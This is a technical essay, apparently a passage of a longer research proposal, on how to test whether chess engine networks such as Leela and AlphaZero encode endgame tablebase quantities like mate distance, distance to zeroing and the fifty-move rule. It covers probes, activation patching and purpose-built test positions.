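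The main limitation is that the puzzles are not tablebase positions. Sandmann and colleagues sorted moves into winning, drawing and losing with a short Stockfish search, which is strong evidence but not proof. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) also relies on engine scores, which it treats as a useful yardstick but not as ground truth. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles the solution ends in mate, so the result is certain, but the averages above do not separate these puzzles from the others. The puzzles are also mostly sacrifices. For this network on sharp positions, the measurement favours "value of its own play" over "value under perfect play", but it doesn't show whether the same holds in a quiet ending, or whether the output follows WDL50, DTM or DTZ there.

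### Two observations from practice

Mixing network values with tablebase results led an early version of Leela to misplay winning positions. According to LCZero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018), version 0.17.0 looked up WDL tables but not DTZ tables. It could use the WDL tables only directly after a capture or a pawn move, and had to play all other positions unaided. With seven pieces and a 99% chance of winning, it would sometimes give away material to reach a six-piece position that the table listed as won, because the table's value of 100% was higher than the network's 99%. Leela then often failed to win the harder ending, and sometimes lost.

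Both numbers could be right, because the 99% estimated the result of Leela's own play and the 100% gave the result of perfect play. If the network's own estimate for the six-piece ending had been, for example, 60%, comparing it with 99% would have led Leela to keep the material. A DTZ table might not have prevented the sacrifice, since DTZ can favour giving up a queen, but it would have supplied a winning move on every later turn. LCZero calls such failures "not rare" but gives no counts, and adds that the tables improved Leela's play on average.

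The endgame network Ender's evaluations of drawn endings also fell after training with random clock values, from 2.5 to 0.2. By the pawn conversion quoted earlier, this is a fall in expected score from 81% to 53%, much closer to the 50% of a draw. Ender may have used a different scale.

A drawn position stays drawn at any value of the fifty-move clock, so it is not obvious why the clock should matter here. One possibility is that games starting with a high clock soon ended under the fifty-move rule, before the weaker side could blunder, so more drawn endings were correctly labelled as draws. But the same training would also label many slow wins as draws. If Ender's evaluations of won endings fell as well, the network may have learned to score endings in general closer to a draw. The forum post reports only the drawn endings, so it cannot rule this out.

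### How to score agreement

A direct comparison needs a score for the probabilities themselves. For a head with three outputs, the natural reference is WDL50 with the clock input set to zero, counting cursed wins and blessed losses as draws. Let q_W, q_D and q_L be the outputs, and let y_k be 1 for the correct result and 0 for the other two. Two standard scores, both lower for better predictions, are:

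- Log loss = −ln(q of the correct result)
- Brier score = Σ_k (q_k − y_k)²

Log loss and the Brier score both reward confidence in the right result and penalise confidence in a wrong one, whereas classification accuracy treats 51% and 99% alike. Log loss becomes infinite if the head gives the correct result a probability of zero, so a single output rounded to zero can make the average infinite. The Brier score avoids this problem because it never exceeds 2.

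The same prediction can score well against WDL and badly against WDL50. Suppose the head gives a cursed win the probabilities (0.95, 0.05, 0). Against WDL, the log loss is 0.05 and the Brier score is 0.005, both excellent. Against WDL50, the log loss is 3.0 and the Brier score is 1.8, close to the worst possible Brier score.

A head with a single output v is usually scored by the squared difference between v and the tablebase result, which is +1, 0 or −1. In a drawn position, the win-draw-loss predictions (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) get the same score because both correspond to v = 0, whereas their Brier scores are 0 and 1.5.

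Scores also need a baseline. Haque reports that queen v rook has 80.7% wins for the queen, 15.7% for the rook and 3.5% draws. A head that output these three frequencies for every position would have a log loss of 0.58, and one that always predicted a win for the queen would be right four times out of five. A log loss above zero doesn't always indicate poor training, either. In the earlier model of fallible play, a perfectly trained head gives a 50-move win a 78% chance, which results in a log loss of 0.25 against the tablebase. Scoring the same outputs against the results of new self-play games would separate the effect of poor training from that of fallible play.

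The input can also distort the scores. Leela's networks take preceding positions as input, but a tablebase position comes without them, and Sandmann and colleagues note that Leela fills the gaps with copies of the current position. Such input is rare in real games, so it is worth checking whether the outputs change with a plausible history.

A win probability and a distance in plies have no common scale, so distances need a measure that compares only order, such as a rank correlation. If positions are ranked from highest to lowest win probability and from shortest to longest DTM, the correlation is +1 when the two orders match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The calculation should include only true wins, preferably from a single ending with the same side to move.

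Pooling wins, draws and losses inflates the rank correlation between value outputs and tablebase results, because a head can score highly just by separating the three outcomes. Suppose the positions are split equally among wins, draws and losses, and the head separates the three groups perfectly but orders the positions within each group at random. If the tablebase scale runs from quick wins through slow wins, draws and slow losses to quick losses, the rank correlation is about 0.91 over all positions but 0 among the wins alone.

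Even among wins, a correlation with DTM may not be specific to DTM. In rook v bare king, the winner has nothing to capture and no pawn to move, so DTM and DTZ are equal in every won position and any output correlates equally with both.

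## Reading tablebase quantities from hidden activations

A network may encode a tablebase distance even when its value head's output matches that distance poorly. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes a Leela transformer with 15 layers that computes 768 numbers for each square, or 49,152 for the whole board. Its value head reduces each square's 768 numbers to 32, then turns the resulting 2,048 numbers into three scores for a win, a draw and a loss. The layers before the head could hold a mate distance that these scores leave out.

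This is most likely in easily won positions. Suppose that the winner's error rate ε in the earlier toy model of fallible play is 0.001% per move. A mate in 5 moves (9 plies) then succeeds 99.995% of the time, and a mate in 40 (79 plies) 99.96% of the time. Leela displays probabilities in whole thousandths, so it would show both as certain wins. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), still differ clearly, at 9.9 and 7.8, so a researcher should read the head's scores before the network converts them to probabilities. But the difference has little effect on the training loss. A head that gave both positions 99.96% would increase its average log loss on the shorter win by only about 0.00025.

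The earlier layers are more likely to encode distance because they also feed the policy head, which has to pick out the mating move. In some networks they feed a moves-left head as well.

### What probes of chess networks have found

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations. Their targets were the components of Stockfish 8's evaluation function, including its total score, and 116 concepts that they programmed themselves. They sampled positions from 100,000 human games, using up to 100,000 positions to fit each probe and 30,000 others to test the probes for numerical concepts. AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks of layers with 16,384 activations after each, and they fitted a separate linear probe after every block. A penalty on large weights pushed most of the weights to zero. For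 numerical concepts, the score was

r² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value, ŷ the probe's prediction and ȳ the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

A probe for Stockfish's total score reached an r² above 0.75 after ten blocks. McGrath and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on the raw input, and trained probes to predict random numbers instead of the concept. Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the input, so the network's computation had made them more accessible.

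For threats and material imbalance, r² peaked in the early blocks and then fell sharply. Either the network had used the information and discarded it, or later blocks encoded it in a form that a weighted sum cannot read. A search for mate distances should therefore cover every layer. Most of the concepts that the probes predicted badly involved pawns, possibly because the penalty on weights makes it hard to cover pawns on many squares. DTZ depends heavily on pawn moves, so probes may predict it badly too.

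The concept closest to a tablebase distance was whether the opponent threatens mate in one move, and the probes detected it more accurately in later blocks. Training may have done less to make AlphaZero encode longer mates, because in 80% of its self-play games a player resigned if the expected score fell to 5% or less. Many won games would therefore have stopped well before mate.

Jenner and colleagues probed for future moves instead of concepts. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that their Leela network solved and a much smaller network did not. Their probe took the destination square of the first move and predicted that of the third ply, the same player's next move. It compared the activations of pairs of squares and was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. The 92% was measured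 on sharp positions with one clearly best line, so it is weak evidence about quiet endings in which many moves win.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiment to the fifth and seventh plies. Accuracy fell with distance and was low for the seventh ply, but still higher than for a random network. It also dropped sharply at the last layer. If this kind of look-ahead were the only source of distance information, a probe might distinguish a mate in 3 plies from one in 7, but not a mate in 41 plies from one in 79. To separate the longer mates, the network would need to have learned which features of a position usually go with a slow win.

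In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) probed Maia-2, a transformer that predicts human moves at a given rating. They probed for 172 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a piece is under threat, and changed the rating while keeping the positions and the network's weights fixed. Average probe accuracy was about 96% after both of the network's transformer blocks. For a typical concept, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.57 percentage points across the 11 rating levels, even though the predicted moves changed from blunders to best moves.

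These four studies show that simple probes can extract engine scores, tactical features and the next few moves from chess networks. None of them used WDL50, DTM or DTZ as a target, so they did not test whether the same networks encode how far away a mate or a pawn move is.

### Networks that output exact mate distances

Hand-built networks show that this kind of architecture can represent DTM, at least in small endings. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, the language model Claude Opus 5 wrote the weights of two such networks without any training on games. It solved each ending by retrograde analysis, then stored the distances in the weights. One network is the rook network described earlier, which mates from every position. The other mates from all 144,508 legal positions with a queen against a bare king and White to move, in at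 most 10 moves, which is the maximum under perfect play.

The storage method is a lookup table written as a network. The input x is a list of n = 192 zeros and ones, one for each combination of the three pieces and 64 squares. For a stored position s in the same format, one hidden unit computes

max(0, x·(2s − 1) + z − (n − 1))

where z is the number of zeros in s. The result is 1 if x and s are identical and 0 otherwise. With one such unit for every position, the next layer only has to multiply each unit by the distance stored for it and add up the results.

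A linear probe on this hidden layer would fail on held-out positions. Each position activates its own unit, so fitting the probe on some positions doesn't determine the weights needed for the others. The network outputs DTM perfectly, but its hidden layer contains no general pattern of distance for a probe to detect. Success on held-out positions is therefore evidence of a more compact encoding than a table.

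Trained networks cannot use this method for larger endings. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 109 million parameters, far fewer than the number of positions in the seven-piece tables. The constructed networks also cannot separate DTM from DTZ, because the two are equal in every won position of both endings.

### A probe for each metric

The proposed design, based on the method of McGrath and colleagues, is to run the network on tablebase positions, store the activations after every layer, and fit one linear probe per layer and metric. Using the same positions for DTM and DTZ would make the scores comparable.

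| Target | Positions | Form of the probe | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDL50 | all results, clock at zero | classification into five results | accuracy averaged over the five results |
| DTM | true wins, clock at zero | regression on ln(1 + DTM) | r² within each ending |
| DTZ50 | the same true wins | regression on ln(1 + DTZ50) | r² within each ending |
| DTM50 | wins at several clock values | regression on ln(1 + DTM50) | r² within each ending |
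| Halfmove clock | every position with several clock values | regression on the clock | r² |

For WDL50, the probe computes five weighted sums of the activations h and converts them into probabilities:

P(result k) = exp(w_k·h + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j·h + b_j)

This does not assume that the five results are equally spaced or lie along one line. The positions need to be balanced across the five results because cursed wins are rare in most endings. In queen and pawn against queen, a probe that classified every cursed win as a true win would still be right for 99.98% of the attacker's wins with the attacker to move. Measuring accuracy separately for each result and then averaging exposes this failure.

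The probe's mistakes, like its accuracy, help show what the activations encode. Training on good self-play games does little to make a network separate cursed wins from draws, because both have the same label. If the probe confuses cursed wins with draws but not with true wins, this suggests that the activations follow the fifty-move rule. Confusing them with true wins suggests that the activations follow plain WDL, which ignores the rule. If the probe separates all five results, the layer contains a distinction that the value head's three outputs cannot represent.

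The regressions leave out draws, which have no distance. They also need a separate probe for lost positions, because short distances are good for the winner and bad for the loser. Taking logarithms stops the longest wins from dominating the fit. If the probe predicts mate in 17 plies instead of 9, and in 87 instead of 79, both errors are 8 plies, but on the ln(1 + distance) scale they are 0.59 and 0.10, which better reflects how badly the probe misjudged each position. DTZ labels from Syzygy need correcting for the format's rounding and the 100 it adds to some values before taking the logarithm.

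The clock needs its own probe because it is part of the input but not of the arrangement of pieces. AlphaZero receives it as a number repeated on all 64 squares, so a linear probe can read it perfectly from the raw input. Probing later layers can show how far into the network it stays readable. One way to test whether the network also combines the clock with DTZ50 is to vary the clock from 0 to 99 in a truly won position with a DTZ50 of 40. WDL50, DTM and DTZ50 stay the same, but the actual result changes from a win to a draw when the clock passes 60. If the network has combined the two numbers, a separate win-or-draw probe should detect that change. Successful probes for the clock and for DTZ50 would not be enough to show that the network combines them.

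Leela normally receives the preceding positions as input. When Jenner and colleagues tried several substitutes for them, the output usually changed little but sometimes changed a lot for no clear reason. They therefore trained the network further until it gave the same output with or without the earlier positions, and it remained equally strong. Probing this version would remove one source of noise.

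### Ruling out easier explanations

A probe can score well even if the network doesn't represent distance to mate. In rook against bare king, mates tend to be shorter when the defending king is near the edge, and a weighted sum of the raw input can capture that. Fitting the same probe to the raw input shows how much of the score such cues explain.

A probe on an untrained network is a separate baseline. Even random layers mix the input into many new combinations, some of which happen to help the probe. This is probably why Jenner and colleagues' probe reached 15% on a network with random weights, when guessing among 64 squares would give about 2%. A DTM probe should clearly beat both baselines before anyone attributes its accuracy to training.

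The random targets that McGrath and colleagues used are an easier test to pass. If every position gets an independent random number, no probe can predict the numbers for new positions, so a score above zero mainly indicates a fault in the data. One likely fault in endgame data is that a position appears in the fitting set and its mirrored form appears in the test set. A position without pawns has up to eight rotated or reflected versions, all with the same DTM, and they should all go into the same set.

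Material is a more serious problem. With White to move, queen against bare king takes at most 19 plies to mate, and two bishops against a knight can take 155. A probe fitted to both endings could get a high r² by detecting whether Black has a knight. Calculating r² separately for each ending prevents this. In endings with pawns, positions also need to be matched on features such as how far the pawns have advanced, because a pawn close to promotion usually shortens both distance to mate and distance to zeroing.

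A stricter test is to fit the probe on some combinations of pieces and score it on others. If a probe fitted on rook endings also ranks wins correctly by distance in queen endings, the network probably encodes distance in a similar way in both. If the probe fails, the network may encode distance differently in queen endings, or it may not encode it there at all. Fitting a new probe on queen endings would distinguish between these two explanations.

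The activations also have to add something to the value output. Since value outputs can follow DTM when the training games contain mistakes, a probe that merely recovers the win probability may predict DTM too. To test for this, first predict the logarithm of DTM from the value head's three scores alone, and then from those scores and the activations together. The share of the remaining variation that the activations explain is

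(R²_both − R²_value) / (1 − R²_value)

where both R² values come from positions not used for fitting. If the value scores alone reach 0.50 and adding the activations raises this to 0.80, the activations explain 60% of what was left.

The first step, predicting DTM from the value output, must allow for a nonlinear relationship. In the toy model, the number of moves to mate is m = ln P(win) / ln(1 − ε), so the value output determines m completely, but a linear fit to the probabilities would leave errors. The activations could then appear to add information when they only correct for the curvature. If the network has a moves-left head, the first step should also include that head's prediction. If the activations then no longer improve the prediction of DTM, the probe may have found only the expected length of the network's own games.

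### From decoding to use

Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. At the lowest ratings, for example, Maia-2 chose the best move in only 14.4% of the test positions, although probes could still detect the relevant concepts. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which converts the activations into moves and holds 8.2% of the network's parameters, accuracy rose to 82.8%. The activations therefore held enough information to choose strong moves, but the original final layer did not use it to do so. Since the retraining used the correct moves as targets, it doesn't show which concepts the original network had been using.

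Leela has a similar gap between its layers and its output. Sandmann and colleagues identified their forgotten puzzles by passing the activations of intermediate layers directly to the policy head. In 63.4% of those puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the final layer's last processing step. In 97.0% of them, the value head also gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the chosen move. When the researchers adjusted the activations to counter Leela's preference for safe moves, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

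Activation patching tests directly whether an output depends on particular activations. In Jenner and colleagues' version, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on a puzzle and record the log-odds of the correct move.
2. Change the position slightly, for example by adding or removing a pawn, so that the move is no longer good. Run the network again and store its activations.
3. Return to the original puzzle, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with those from the changed position.
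4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and measure how far the log-odds of the correct move fall.

The choice of changed position matters because moving a piece to an obviously different place would alter activations everywhere. Jenner and colleagues kept only changes that cut Leela's probability for the best move to below 10% while hardly affecting a much weaker network. Such changes tend to alter the tactics several plies ahead but not the general look of the position.

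Replacing the activations on the third ply's destination square in layer 10 reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The average reduction was only 0.55 for the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the changed square. The network therefore uses information stored on the third ply's square to choose its first move. The experiment measured effects on the policy output but not on the value output.

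Decoding and patching can also give different results. Cruz could decode the opponent's replies from the activations, but patching the squares they went to had no clear effect when no other move in the line went to those squares. Either the network does not use this information, or it stores copies in several places, so replacing one changes little. He also found that one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, matters most in lines that end in mate, while another matters more in lines that do not. A network with separate mechanisms for mates and other wins could depend on DTM in some positions and on something closer to DTZ in others.

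For tablebase metrics, patching a whole square is too crude. Two positions with different mate distances also differ in where the pieces stand, and the patch transfers all of these differences. A narrower intervention changes only what the probe reads. Let h_A and h_B be the activations for two wins in the same ending, and let w be the weights of the DTM probe. Replace h_A with

h′ = h_A + ((w·h_B − w·h_A) / ‖w‖²) w

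The probe's predicted distance for position A now equals its prediction for position B, and the activation's components orthogonal to w are unchanged. If the value head uses this distance information, replacing a long distance with a short one should raise the log-odds of a win. Changes of the same size in random directions serve as a control.

The DTM and DTZ probes may have similar weights, in which case changing one prediction also changes the other. Subtracting the overlap solves this. With w_M for the DTM weights and w_Z for the DTZ weights, the direction

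w_M − ((w_M·w_Z) / ‖w_Z‖²) w_Z

changes the predicted DTM and leaves the predicted DTZ exactly as it was. Swapping the two sets of weights gives the opposite test. Both work best on positions where the two distances really do disagree, such as those in the next section.

If altering the activations has no effect on the output, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use distance, because it may store distance in more than one place. A large effect can also mislead. McGrath and colleagues warn that altered activations can be unlike any that occur in normal use, and the later layers may then produce nonsense. Small changes that shift the output gradually and in the expected direction are more convincing than one large change. The value, policy and moves-left outputs also need separate measurements, since a network could use DTM to predict the length of the game without using it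 to evaluate the position.

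## Test positions on which the metrics disagree

In most won endings, the metrics agree. A position a few plies from mate is usually a true win with a capture or pawn move close by, so a value head that follows one metric also correlates with the others. Finding out which metric it follows requires test positions on which the metrics disagree. This comparison is a proposal, and no published study appears to have run it on a chess network.

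The closest precedents for the proposed test are consistency checks, which compare an engine's evaluations of related positions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) uses four kinds of pair whose evaluations should be equal or nearly equal: a position before and after a forced move, a board and its rotated or reflected version, a position and its mirror image, and a position before and after the engine's own recommended move. Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Accuracy* that Leela and Stockfish violated all four checks. The proposed test adds pairs whose evaluations should differ under some metrics but not others, and it varies the halfmove clock.

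The older checks also measure noise, because any spread in the head's outputs across rotated and reflected versions of a position without pawns is error. A difference in output between two test positions means little unless it exceeds that spread. The outputs should come from a single pass without search. Chan and colleagues describe earlier tests in which Stockfish became much more consistent as it searched deeper, so a search can hide faults in the network's own evaluation.

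### One board, a hundred clock values

Haworth lists a position with a white king on c2 and bishops on e4 and h2 against a black king on a3 and knights on a2 and g6, with Black to move. White has a true win with a DTZ of 14 and a DTZ50 of 56. By the clock condition given earlier, White wins when the clock plus 56 is at most 100, so WDL50, adjusted for the clock, is a win for White from 0 to 44 and a draw from 45 to 99. If the clock starts at 44, it is at 99 when White makes the decisive capture on ply 56. If it starts at 45, Black's move just before the capture would bring it to 100, so Black claims the draw.

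DTM, DTZ and DTZ50 do not depend on the clock, so a head that followed any of them would give the same output at all hundred clock values. White can force a capture within 14 plies, which is soon enough up to a clock of 86, but the next phase takes too long after this quick capture. An output that stayed high until 86 would therefore be wrong, and would suggest that the network had learned whether White can capture in time but not whether the next phase would take too long.

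As the clock advances, the correct answer can change only once, from a win to a draw. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (Seven, 2026) gives a short proof that a position won at one clock value is won at every lower value, because the same strategy works with more time to spare. A win probability that rises as the clock advances is therefore a fault, whatever the DTZ50. Seven defines H(P) as the highest clock value at which position P is still won. For a true win, H(P) = 100 − DTZ50, which is 44 here.

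A head trained on imperfect games should fall gradually instead of in one step. Suppose that each White move has a 20% chance of wasting time, that a wasted move delays the capture by two plies, and that neither side makes any other mistake. White needs 28 useful moves and can afford at most (44 − c)/2 wasted ones from a clock of c. The chance of winning is

P(win | c) = Σ C(27 + k, k) · 0.8²⁸ · 0.2ᵏ, summed over whole numbers k from 0 to (44 − c)/2

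where k is the number of wasted moves and C(27 + k, k) counts the orders in which they can occur.

| Clock | WDL50 at that clock | Chance of winning in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | win | over 99.9% |
| 10 | win | 99.8% |
| 20 | win | 96% |
| 30 | win | 60% |
| 40 | win | 4% |
| 44 | win | 0.2% |
| 45 to 99 | draw | 0% |

A head that gives White 4% at a clock of 40 disagrees badly with the tablebase but could still match the results of the games it was trained on. If defenders also make mistakes, White sometimes gets the capture early, and the curve stays slightly above zero beyond 45.

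Sweeps over many positions can show whether the network has learned the rule or merely lowers its evaluation whenever the clock is high, which a single sweep cannot. For each position, the clock value at which the win probability drops below 50% can be plotted against DTZ50. Perfect play gives a slope of −1, since every extra ply of DTZ50 moves the drop one ply earlier. In the model above, White needs DTZ50/0.8 plies on average, so the slope is about −1.25. A network that lowers all evaluations alike gives a slope near zero.

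A sweep of Stockfish's final evaluation across clock values would decline smoothly even if its network had learned nothing about the clock, because the engine's code reduces the evaluation as the clock rises. Ronald de Man, posting as syzygy (2025) in *Why don't engines consider the 50-move rule?*, quotes the line of code, which subtracts v × clock / 212 from an evaluation v. The reduction is about 21% at clocks of both 44 and 45, and only 47% at 99. An earlier version reduced the evaluation all the way to zero, but automated tuning replaced it. Another user, chrisw, adds that a few milliseconds of search would take the engine past the limit and bring the score to 0.0 if the position really is drawn.

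A head's output can also fall gradually if it follows DTM50, since the shortest mate gets longer as the clock rises. In the two-knights position with 25 different mate distances, DTZ50 is 44, so all 25 occur at clock values from 0 to 56. A better control is the two-knights position described earlier in which mate takes 17 plies up to a clock of 90 and 207 plies at 91 and 92. The output of a head that followed DTM50 would stay level up to 90 and drop at 91, whereas WDL50 changes only at 93.

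A flat line can come from the software rather than the network, so the software should be checked first. Leela Chess Zero's *Large Elo fluctuations starting from ID253* (2018) records that the playing program did not use the clock input, although the training data contained it. A sweep through that program would have been flat whatever the network had learned. The developers also noted that the clock was the only input they had not scaled. It ran from 0 to 99, while all the others were 0 or 1. They fixed the missing input in version 0.10, but later concluded that overfitting explained more of the playing-strength problems than the bug did.

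### True and cursed wins with the same mate distance

The next set pairs a true win with a cursed win that has the same pieces, side to move and DTM. Huntington and Haworth list two positions that nearly meet these conditions. In both, Black is to move with a king and queen against White's king on g6, rook on h7 and pawn on f4.

- With the black king on a6 and the queen on e7, Black has a true win. DTM is 163, DTZ is 3 and DTZ50 is 41.
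- With the black king on a1 and the queen on h1, the win is cursed. DTM is 165 and DTZ is 3. After 1...Qe4+ 2.f5, White can hold out for a fifty-move draw.

The two positions have the same WDL and DTZ values, and their DTM values differ by only one full move. In the earlier toy model, with a 0.5% risk of losing the win on each move, their win probabilities would be 66.3% and 66.0%. Under WDL50, however, one is a win and the other is a draw. If the head rates the WDL50 win 40 points higher, neither mate distance nor the closeness of the next pawn move explains the gap.

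Such pairs are rare in this ending, because the fifty-move rule turns only 0.02% of the queen's wins into draws when the side with the queen is to move. Most of the set should come from two bishops against two knights and from two knights against a pawn, where both kinds of win are common. The pairs also have to be matched on DTZ. For example, one two-knights position is a true win with a DTM of 181, and another is a cursed win with a DTM of 169. The cursed win is shorter by DTM, so a higher rating for the true win would be evidence against DTM. But the cursed win has a DTZ of 164, against about 30 for the true win, so either WDL50 or DTZ could explain that rating.

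The labels need checking, because Huntington and Haworth give that true win a DTZ50 of 56 in one list and 58 in another. The last clock value at which the position is still won would be 44 or 42 respectively, and only a fresh lookup can show which is correct. Syzygy's rounding can also shift the point where the win becomes a draw by one ply.

### Equal on one distance, different on the other

Comparing DTM with DTZ requires positions that are all true wins, because differences between true and cursed wins would also reflect the fifty-move rule. The two positions in each pair have the same value for one distance and different values for the other.

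For equal DTZ, queen and pawn against queen supplies a clear example with White to move:

- White has a king on b7, a queen on f3 and a pawn on e2 against a king on a1 and a queen on a4. DTM is 33.
- White has a king on f5, a queen on d8 and a pawn on d2 against a king on h2 and a queen on b1. DTM is 163.

DTZ and DTZ50 are 1 in both positions, and each pawn is still on its starting square. A head that followed the result or DTZ would rate the positions equally. DTM differs greatly between them, but so does the chance of winning under fallible play, which is 92% and 66% at a 0.5% risk per move. This pair therefore cannot show whether a head knows mate distances or estimates difficulty. White is also in check in the longer win but not in the shorter one, and a full set would have to balance this difference.

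Two positions with two bishops against two knights have the same DTM (133) and DTZ50 (55) but different DTZ. DTZ is 1 in the first, where White can capture a knight at once and keep the win if the fifty-move rule is ignored, and 9 in the second. If the value head rates the first position higher, that would fit DTZ but not DTM or DTZ50. It could also fit DTM50, which is 149 plies in the first position and 179 in the second. The tables contain pairs with larger gaps in DTZ, and the experiment should use the ones whose DTM50 values are also close.

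As with the probes, the comparison should use the head's scores before the head converts them into probabilities, because many of these wins will have the same displayed probability.

### Best moves that differ

Comparing the values after each of two alternative moves from the same position removes most differences in material and piece placement. Two types of position are enough to distinguish DTM, DTZ and DTZ50.

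In the queen ending with a DTM of 163, DTM favours a different move from DTZ and DTZ50. The black queen on b1 is giving check, and White can block it with 1.d3. This pawn move keeps the true win, so it is optimal by DTZ and DTZ50. But the position after 1.d3, which Huntington and Haworth also list, has a DTM of 240, so the move makes the shortest mate 78 plies longer than necessary. By DTM, White should play a quiet move instead.

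After 1.d3, the next zeroing move is exactly 100 plies away, so White has no plies to spare. If White has a 2% chance of wasting time on each move, the chance of completing all fifty moves without a delay is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A head that estimates the result of imperfect play should rate 1.d3 far below a quiet win with time to spare, although both are true wins.

The earlier two-bishops position separates DTZ50 from DTM and DTZ, which both favour taking a knight with 1.Bxg6, although only 1.Bd6 wins under the fifty-move rule. Haworth gives a position with an even more tempting capture. White has a king on e8 and bishops on a3 and g6 against a king on d2, a queen on h7 and a knight on b8. Capturing the queen with 1.Bxh7 is optimal by DTZ, but the resulting ending of two bishops against a knight takes too long to win under the rule. The right move is 1.Bb4+, with a DTZ50 of 7. A preference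 for the capture could come from DTZ or from counting material, so positions like this should be paired with others in which taking the queen does win.

The table lists the predictions for the examples. "Fallible play" means a head that has learned the results of good but imperfect games under the fifty-move rule.

| Comparison | WDL50 | DTM | DTZ | Fallible play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock from 0 to 99, DTZ50 of 56 | win to 44, then draw | no change | no change | gradual fall |
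| True v cursed win, queen v rook and pawn | win v draw | almost equal | equal | true win higher |
| DTM of 33 v 163, DTZ of 1 | equal | shorter mate higher | equal | shorter mate higher |
| DTZ of 1 v 9, DTM of 133 | equal | equal | nearer capture higher | depends on difficulty |
| 1.d3 v a quiet true win | equal | quiet move higher | 1.d3 higher | quiet move higher |
| 1.Bd6 v 1.Bxg6 | 1.Bd6 higher | 1.Bxg6 higher | 1.Bxg6 higher | 1.Bd6 higher |

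### From a mismatch to an explanation

No single comparison identifies what the network has learned, because several causes can produce the same mismatch. Each pattern needs a further test.

| Pattern | Candidate explanations | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The output rates cursed wins as wins | no clock input; rule not learned; too few such games; labels that ignore the rule | inspect the input and labels, run the clock sweep, then train on more of these endings |
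| The output falls gradually as DTM rises | an estimate of difficulty; a representation of mate distance; a target softened with game length | play games from the positions and see whether DTM predicts the output beyond the observed results |
| The output responds to DTZ but not to DTM | progress towards the next capture or pawn move; rescored labels; detection of an undefended piece | separate captures from pawn moves and compare networks trained with and without rescoring |
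| A probe recovers WDL50 but the output does not follow it | information present but unused; a probe that computes the answer from the input | compare with a probe on the input, then alter the activations or retrain only the value head |

A network without a clock input could still learn to call a cursed win a draw, because it is a draw at every clock value if the defender plays well and claims. The missing input therefore does not by itself explain overrated cursed wins, although it would prevent the network from reproducing the step in the clock sweep. If the output responds correctly to the clock in true wins but still rates cursed wins as wins, the network probably fails to recognise that a later phase will take too long. More training on such endings can then show whether the cause was too few examples. Kappe's random clock values, described earlier, can be used to produce these examples,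 but the new games should include both true and cursed wins. Otherwise the network could improve on cursed wins by rating every slow ending as a draw.

Some evidence suggests that a decline with DTM would reflect difficulty. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) tested BT4, a newer Leela transformer, on Lichess mate puzzles without search. BT4 solved 99.6% of mates in one, 97.0% of mates in two, 89.0% in three, 77.6% in four and 70.7% in five. There were 20,000 puzzles at each length except mate in five, which had 5,000. If the network fails more often when mate is further away, an accurate estimate of its results must also be lower in those positions. This evidence is not conclusive, because the test measured moves rather than value outputs and puzzle positions are unlike quiet endings.

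The test is to play several hundred games from each position, using the same amount of search as the training games, and record how often the stronger side wins. A regression can then predict the value output from this win rate, first alone and then with DTM as a second predictor. If adding DTM improves the fit on held-out positions, the output depends on mate distance in some way that the win rate does not explain. If it doesn't, difficulty is the simpler explanation.

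When testing whether a network responds to DTZ, it matters whether the zeroing move is a capture or a pawn push. A network that has learned to detect undefended pieces would rate positions with an immediate capture highly but would not respond to an available pawn push. A network trained on rescored results should respond to both in endings small enough for the tables, because either move can lead to the next position that the server looks up. Comparing two networks that differ only in rescoring would test this directly.

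The last pattern, in which the probe succeeds but the value output does not reflect the rule, is the easiest to misread. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows this problem in a network for Othello, a game in which placing a disc flips some of the opponent's. A probe on the hidden activations classified squares as black, white or empty with 74.5% accuracy. But a probe on simple move features, which recorded where players had put discs but not any flips, reached 76.8%, and adding the activations to those features did not improve accuracy. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty" instead, the probe on move features reached 80.8% and the probe on activations 98.6%. Adding the activations to the features then raised accuracy by 18 points.

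For chess, the comparison probe on the input should also receive simple measures such as the distance between kings. The labels should be relative to the player to move, since the same information can appear absent under one labelling and almost perfectly decodable under another. If a probe on the activations still predicts the labels better than the comparison probe, altering the activations can show whether the value output uses the extra information, and retraining the value head can show whether it could use it.

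### Objections

Endings such as two bishops against two knights hardly ever occur in training games, so a poor result there may be weak evidence about the network's normal evaluations. This limits the cursed-win pairs more than the clock sweep, which needs only a true win that takes a while. King, bishop and knight against king is suitable, and the python-chess example has a true distance of 54 plies, so the last winning clock value is 46. Ordinary rook and queen endings also provide many sweeps. If the step appears there but not in the rare endings, a lack of training examples is a good explanation.

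When a kind of ending is rare or missing in the training data, the labels of earlier positions in the same games can also be distorted. In an earlier design, Braun excluded the late part of very long games from the main training targets and searched those positions less. In the worst period, about one ply in seven was ineligible for training, and 27–32% of games reached the length limit. The network often failed to convert its advantages, which produced more unfinished games with unreliable targets, and those targets made the next networks worse at converting.

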